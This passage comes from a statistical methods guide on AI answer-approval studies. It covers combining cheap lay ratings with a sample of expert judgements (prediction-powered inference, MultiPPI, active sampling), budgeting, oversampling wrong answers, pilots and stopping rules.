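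The fivefold increase is approximate. Pandita and colleagues tested only a few budgets, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings, so the true factor for accuracy could be from about 2 to 10. The best number of ratings per item still varied between measures and datasets. For accuracy, one rating per item worked best on the toxicity data, but 40 worked best on a dataset of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety.

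Treating every verdict as coming from a different person would also make the 400-answer plan look more precise than it is, with a detectable gap of about 8 points instead of 10 or 16. So Pandita and colleagues' finding is a reason to recruit more raters, but not necessarily to collect more ratings of each answer.

If a study needs repeated verdicts, the first extra one is usually the most useful. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured how well other people's labels predicted a held-out person's label for the emotion in a line of dialogue. In all three datasets, the second additional label improved the prediction only 32–38% as much as the first.

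Companies that label images sometimes save money by cancelling repeat assignments that look redundant. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict when a worker would disagree with the majority, and cancelled those assignments before they were done. This removed 35% of the repeats and preserved over 99.9% of the majority labels. An approval study shouldn't copy the method, because it was judged by how well it preserved the majority vote. It would cancel the assignment of a lone expert who would have noticed a persuasive error.

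### Lay raters judge everything, experts judge a sample

In a *two-phase design*, lay raters judge every answer and experts judge a random subset, where each answer has a known chance of selection. The expert verdicts provide an estimate of expert approval across all the answers. Comparing lay ratings of the subset with lay ratings of the full set shows whether the subset happened to be unusual.

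*Prediction-powered inference* is a way of combining the two. Statisticians developed it to combine a few trusted labels with many predictions from a machine learning model, and here the lay ratings take the place of the predictions. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general formula. Let L_all be lay approval on all N answers, and let L_sub and E_sub be lay and expert approval on the n answers in the subset. The estimate of expert approval on all N answers is

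E_sub − λ × (L_sub − L_all).

If lay raters approve the subset more often than the full set, the subset probably contains better or more appealing answers, so experts probably approve it more often too. The formula therefore lowers the expert figure by an amount that depends on the weight λ. Because the subset is random, L_sub − L_all is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, even if lay raters are poor judges.

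Suppose lay raters approve 75% of 2,000 answers. In a random subset of 400, lay raters approve 78% and experts approve 64%. With λ = 0.39, the estimated expert approval rate for all 2,000 answers is 64% − 0.39 × 3% = 62.8%.

#### How many expert judgements this saves

Let V_E and V_L be the variances of the expert and lay ratings across answers, and C their covariance. The difference L_sub − L_all has variance V_L × (1/n − 1/N), and its covariance with E_sub is C × (1/n − 1/N). The variance of the estimate is therefore

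V_E/n − (1/n − 1/N) × (2λC − λ²V_L).

This is smallest when λ = C/V_L. Substituting that value, and writing r for the correlation between expert and lay ratings, gives

V_E × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N].

If there are so many lay ratings that r²/N is negligible, the number of expert judgements needed for a given precision falls by a proportion r². The reduction is 25% for r = 0.5 and 64% for r = 0.8, so 300 or 144 expert judgements, respectively, could replace 400.

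A correlation of 0.8 is hard to reach because single expert verdicts are noisy. If experts approve 61% of answers and two experts disagree on 22% of them, as the physicians in HealthBench did, no other rating can correlate with a single expert's verdict at more than about 0.73. Noise in the lay ratings lowers the correlation further. In the earlier example with approval rates of 75% and 61%, one lay verdict correlates with one expert verdict at 0.34, which saves only 12%. If two lay raters disagree on 20% of answers, averaging four lay verdicts raises the correlation to 0.44 and the saving to 20%. Even unlimited lay verdicts per answer would save only 25%.

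The saving also applies only to the uncertainty that comes from answers and individual verdicts. If the twelve experts are stricter than most of their profession, lay ratings can't reveal it.

#### Lay ratings aren't free

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how to divide a budget between a cheap rater and an expensive one. Applied to lay ratings with the best λ, their formula for the share of answers that experts should judge becomes

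√[(lay cost / expert cost) × (1 − r²)/r²].

Suppose a study's only goal is to estimate expert approval, and a lay rating costs $2 and an expert rating $40. The table compares the cost of 400 expert ratings, $16,000, with that of the cheapest two-phase design that gives the same precision.

| Correlation | Share of answers sent to experts | Expert judgements | Answers with a lay rating | Total cost |
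|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 339 | 875 | $15,300 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 187 | 1,115 | $9,700 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 25% saving shrinks to about 4% once the researchers pay for the lay ratings. At 0.34, they would do better to spend the whole budget on experts. A study that compares tiers has to buy some lay ratings anyway, so those add no extra cost, but buying more to save on experts is worthwhile only when the correlation is high.

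### Why extra lay ratings help the gap less

A tier study usually wants the gap rather than expert approval alone. Subtracting the two-phase estimate of expert approval from L_all gives

gap = (1 − λ) × L_all + λ × L_sub − E_sub.

If λ = 1, the lay ratings get full weight and L_all drops out, leaving L_sub − E_sub. This is the ordinary paired gap on the answers that both tiers judged, so lay ratings of the other answers don't affect it. If λ = 0, the formula compares lay approval on all answers with expert approval on the subset, without using the pairing.

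The best λ is again C/V_L, or 0.39 in the earlier example. With plentiful lay ratings, using it makes the variance of the gap 25% lower than that of the paired gap. The reduction depends on (1 − λ)², so it nearly disappears when the best λ is close to 1.

Before buying lay ratings of extra answers, researchers should consider buying more lay ratings of the answers that experts judge. Suppose experts judge 400 answers once each. With the same inputs as before, and treating the raters as fixed, the standard errors are:

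| Lay ratings | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| One on each of the 400 shared answers | 2.6 points |
| One on each of 1,600 answers, including the 400 | 2.4 points |
| Four on each of the 400 shared answers | 2.3 points |

The last two plans both use 1,600 lay ratings. Concentrating them on the shared answers gives a slightly more precise estimate of the gap and requires 1,200 fewer answers.

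Cowen-Breen and colleagues' method, MultiPPI, calculates how many items each combination of raters should judge and how to weight the results. The user supplies the cost of each combination and an estimate of how the raters' ratings vary together. The method also works with three or more tiers, and it can estimate the difference between two raters' averages.

In three tests with 250 fully labelled items, MultiPPI had lower errors than every alternative at every budget. But all three tests estimated a single average, not a difference, and the cheap raters were language models. The expensive labels came from people in two tests and from a language model in the third. In the test that estimated how often users preferred one chatbot to another, the more expensive of two AI raters correlated no better with people than the cheaper one, so using it alone was never worthwhile. A company may likewise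 find that a middle tier of trained non-specialists correlates no better with experts than its cheapest raters do.

MultiPPI needs good estimates of the variances and correlations to use the budget efficiently, though its results are still valid in large samples if those estimates are wrong. In one test, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time at large budgets, but this didn't happen with 1,000 labelled items. Its theory also assumes that items are independent draws, so it doesn't account for a few experts each judging many answers.

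### Which answers should the experts see?

Experts don't have to judge every kind of answer equally often. *Active sampling* sends them more of the answers on which lay ratings are likely to be a poor guide. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the two ratings, up to a maximum of 100%. To keep the result unbiased, the analyst replaces each answer's lay rating with

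lay rating + (expert verdict − lay rating) / chance of selection

if an expert judged it, and leaves it unchanged if not. The average over all answers is the estimate of expert approval. Without this reweighting, the difficult answers would count too much, as in the earlier examples of choosing items by the raters' verdicts.

The gain depends on how much the error in lay ratings varies between answers. Suppose lay raters are divided on 400 of 1,600 answers and nearly unanimous on the other 1,200, and the budget covers 400 expert verdicts. If the expected squared difference is 0.25 for the divided answers and 0.09 for the rest, the best active plan sends experts 36% of the divided answers and 21% of the rest. This lowers the variance by about 5% compared with sending 25% of each. If the expected squared difference for the near-unanimous answers is 0.01 instead, the best active plan lowers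 the variance by 27%.

That second case assumes that experts almost always agree with a near-unanimous lay tier. Persuasive errors, which nearly all lay raters approve, violate this assumption. A plan based on this assumption sends few of these errors to experts and gives those few very large weights. With a 2% chance of selection, a single expert rejection of a unanimously approved answer lowers estimated expert approval by 3.1 points. A minimum chance of 10% limits the drop to 0.6 points and makes the study much more likely to find such errors.

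The main test by Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in pairwise comparisons. Active sampling needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed to reach the same error. But the expensive rater was a language model (ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash), and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict its verdicts. Crowdworkers will rarely match doctors as closely as the smaller model matched Gemini. In a test with human labels of whether answers were correct and supported by a document, active sampling beat human labels alone but was hardly better than choosing items for human labeling at random. The cheap model's uncertainty didn't vary enough between items to show where human labels were most useful.

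When the cheap rater's errors are too large or its price is too close to the expert's, the method has no advantage and the best plan is to use experts for everything. If the errors are equally common on all answers, or are unpredictable, a random subset works just as well. Yes-or-no verdicts also leave less room for improvement than ratings on a wide scale.

#### Oversampling wrong answers

The case for choosing answers unequally is stronger in a study of false approval. If 90% of a system's answers are correct, 400 randomly chosen answers include only about 40 wrong ones. An expert false approval rate of 25% would then have a standard error of 6.8 points, even ignoring differences between experts. If the researchers have already checked the answers, they can choose 200 wrong and 200 correct ones, which lowers that standard error to 3.1 points. The standard error of a true approval rate of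 85% rises only from 1.9 to 2.5 points.

If the researchers sample at random within the wrong answers and within the correct ones, they don't need to reweight the approval rate for either group. They do need to reweight the overall approval gap, because wrong answers make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all answers.

### Pilots and stopping rules

All these plans depend on numbers that researchers have to estimate from a pilot or a similar study. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the first 200 items of a dataset to set up their sampling plan when they had no related data. At $40 per judgement, that would cost $8,000, half of the expert budget in the example. The pilot verdicts also count towards the final estimate, but only the rest of the budget can benefit from the improved plan.

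Smaller pilots give rough estimates. If lay and expert ratings of 50 answers have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. The saving in expert judgements could then be anywhere from 7% to 47%, before accounting for the cost of the lay ratings. With so much uncertainty, having experts rate a random subset is safer than using an elaborate active plan.

A pilot is more useful for measuring how long a judgement takes. If experts need 22 minutes instead of the expected 16, each judgement costs $55 and the $16,000 covers only about 290. Having two experts judge each pilot answer also gives an early estimate of how often they disagree, which shows whether one expert per answer is enough for the main study.

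Researchers should decide before the main study when to stop collecting verdicts. The simplest rule is to stop at a set number of verdicts or when the money runs out, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. Checking the results every week and stopping as soon as the gap is significant makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. If there is no true gap, testing at the 5% level after each fifth of the data produces a significant result in about 14% of studies.

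Researchers who want the option of stopping early can plan one interim test and use a stricter threshold. Testing once halfway through and once at the end, each at the 2.9% level, keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. When the same twelve experts supply both halves of the data, the two results are more alike than this standard calculation assumes, so the threshold is slightly stricter than necessary.

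The plan should also fix the rule for choosing answers, the minimum chance of selection and the method for setting λ. If experts work faster than expected, the plan can specify how to spend the leftover money, such as on second verdicts for randomly chosen answers. Otherwise the researchers may be tempted to spend it on the answers whose first verdicts surprised them.
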